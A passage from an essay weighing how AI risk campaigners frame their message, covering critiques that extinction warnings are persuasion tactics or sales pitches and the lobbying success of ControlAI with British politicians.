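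Ng compares this to campaigns against nuclear power. He argues that oil companies spread exaggerated fears about reactors, and that people burned coal and oil instead, which caused millions of early deaths through air pollution. The comparison shows that unfounded fear can lead to deaths, but it can't show that fear of AI is unfounded, which is the point in dispute.

His complaint about method is stronger. Selecting messages for their effect doesn't ensure that they are true, even when they are about present-day harms. One advertisement that Blue Rose Research presents as an example opens with the claim that AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years, without giving a source for the projection. Extinction campaigners also use professional persuasion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described an event in Berkeley where people who normally made videos about romance novels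 or tech tips got advice on spreading the message that rogue AI could wipe out humanity.

Trippenbach and colleagues can reply that the harms they emphasize are real, and that people cared about them before campaigners raised them. They also argue that the remedies overlap. Public anger over a child's death might lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which could also help prevent a catastrophe. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a British precedent, the death of the teenager Molly Russell. Her death drew attention to harmful material on Instagram, and the Online Safety Act that followed covers far more than that.

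The overlap is only partial, though. A law requiring tests before a chatbot's release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI never planned to release the main model. An age limit on AI companions would not protect a model from thieves or slow a race between companies. Trippenbach and colleagues recognise that a campaign could stall at symbolic measures like these, and say campaigners must deliberately connect each present harm to wider rules.

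That advice also partly answers Ng. A campaigner can honestly say that chatbots have harmed children, that the same companies are building much more powerful systems, and that both problems call for independent testing. But one who privately thinks fears about jobs are exaggerated, and raises them because they poll well, is doing what Ng describes. A useful check is whether the campaigner could tell the audience why they chose the topic.

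### Are the warnings advertisements?

Critics also suspect that extinction warnings help to sell AI. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that companies seeking enormous sums from investors need to present their technology as very powerful, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could end civilization. Such a machine, he reasons, could surely also handle routine work such as email. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* makes a similar point about Facebook, where earlier alarm suggested to advertisers that the company could persuade anyone of anything.

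Coxon had anticipated the charge, writing in his resignation post that "This is not a marketing stunt." Serazio replies that a warning can be both sincere and good for business, whether or not the speaker intends the benefit. That is true, but it also means the theory is little help in judging whether the warning is correct. If a tobacco company admitted that its cigarettes caused cancer, the admission would be true whatever the company hoped to gain.

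The speaker's interest is still a good reason to look for evidence from people who don't share it, such as Bengio and Hinton, who signed the 2023 statement as university professors. The theory that the warnings are advertisements is also more plausible if they are aimed at investors rather than the public. Most Americans distrust the companies' leaders, and 86% told Quinnipiac that they would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

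AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that talk of extinction helped the largest companies win over politicians and avoid strict rules. AlgorithmWatch thinks it more likely that the companies noticed the story was useful than that they planned it together. The campaign group ControlAI does not fit this view well, because it uses the risk of extinction to argue for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. By November 2025, more than 90 British politicians had backed its statement, according to ControlAI (2025).

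ControlAI's success also limits what campaigners can conclude from the message tests. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* credits a team of three with persuading over a hundred members of parliament, and accepts that extinction was the right subject for those politicians, though not for the general public. A politician in a meeting can ask how the disaster would happen, whereas participants in Trippenbach and colleagues' survey had only a line of text.
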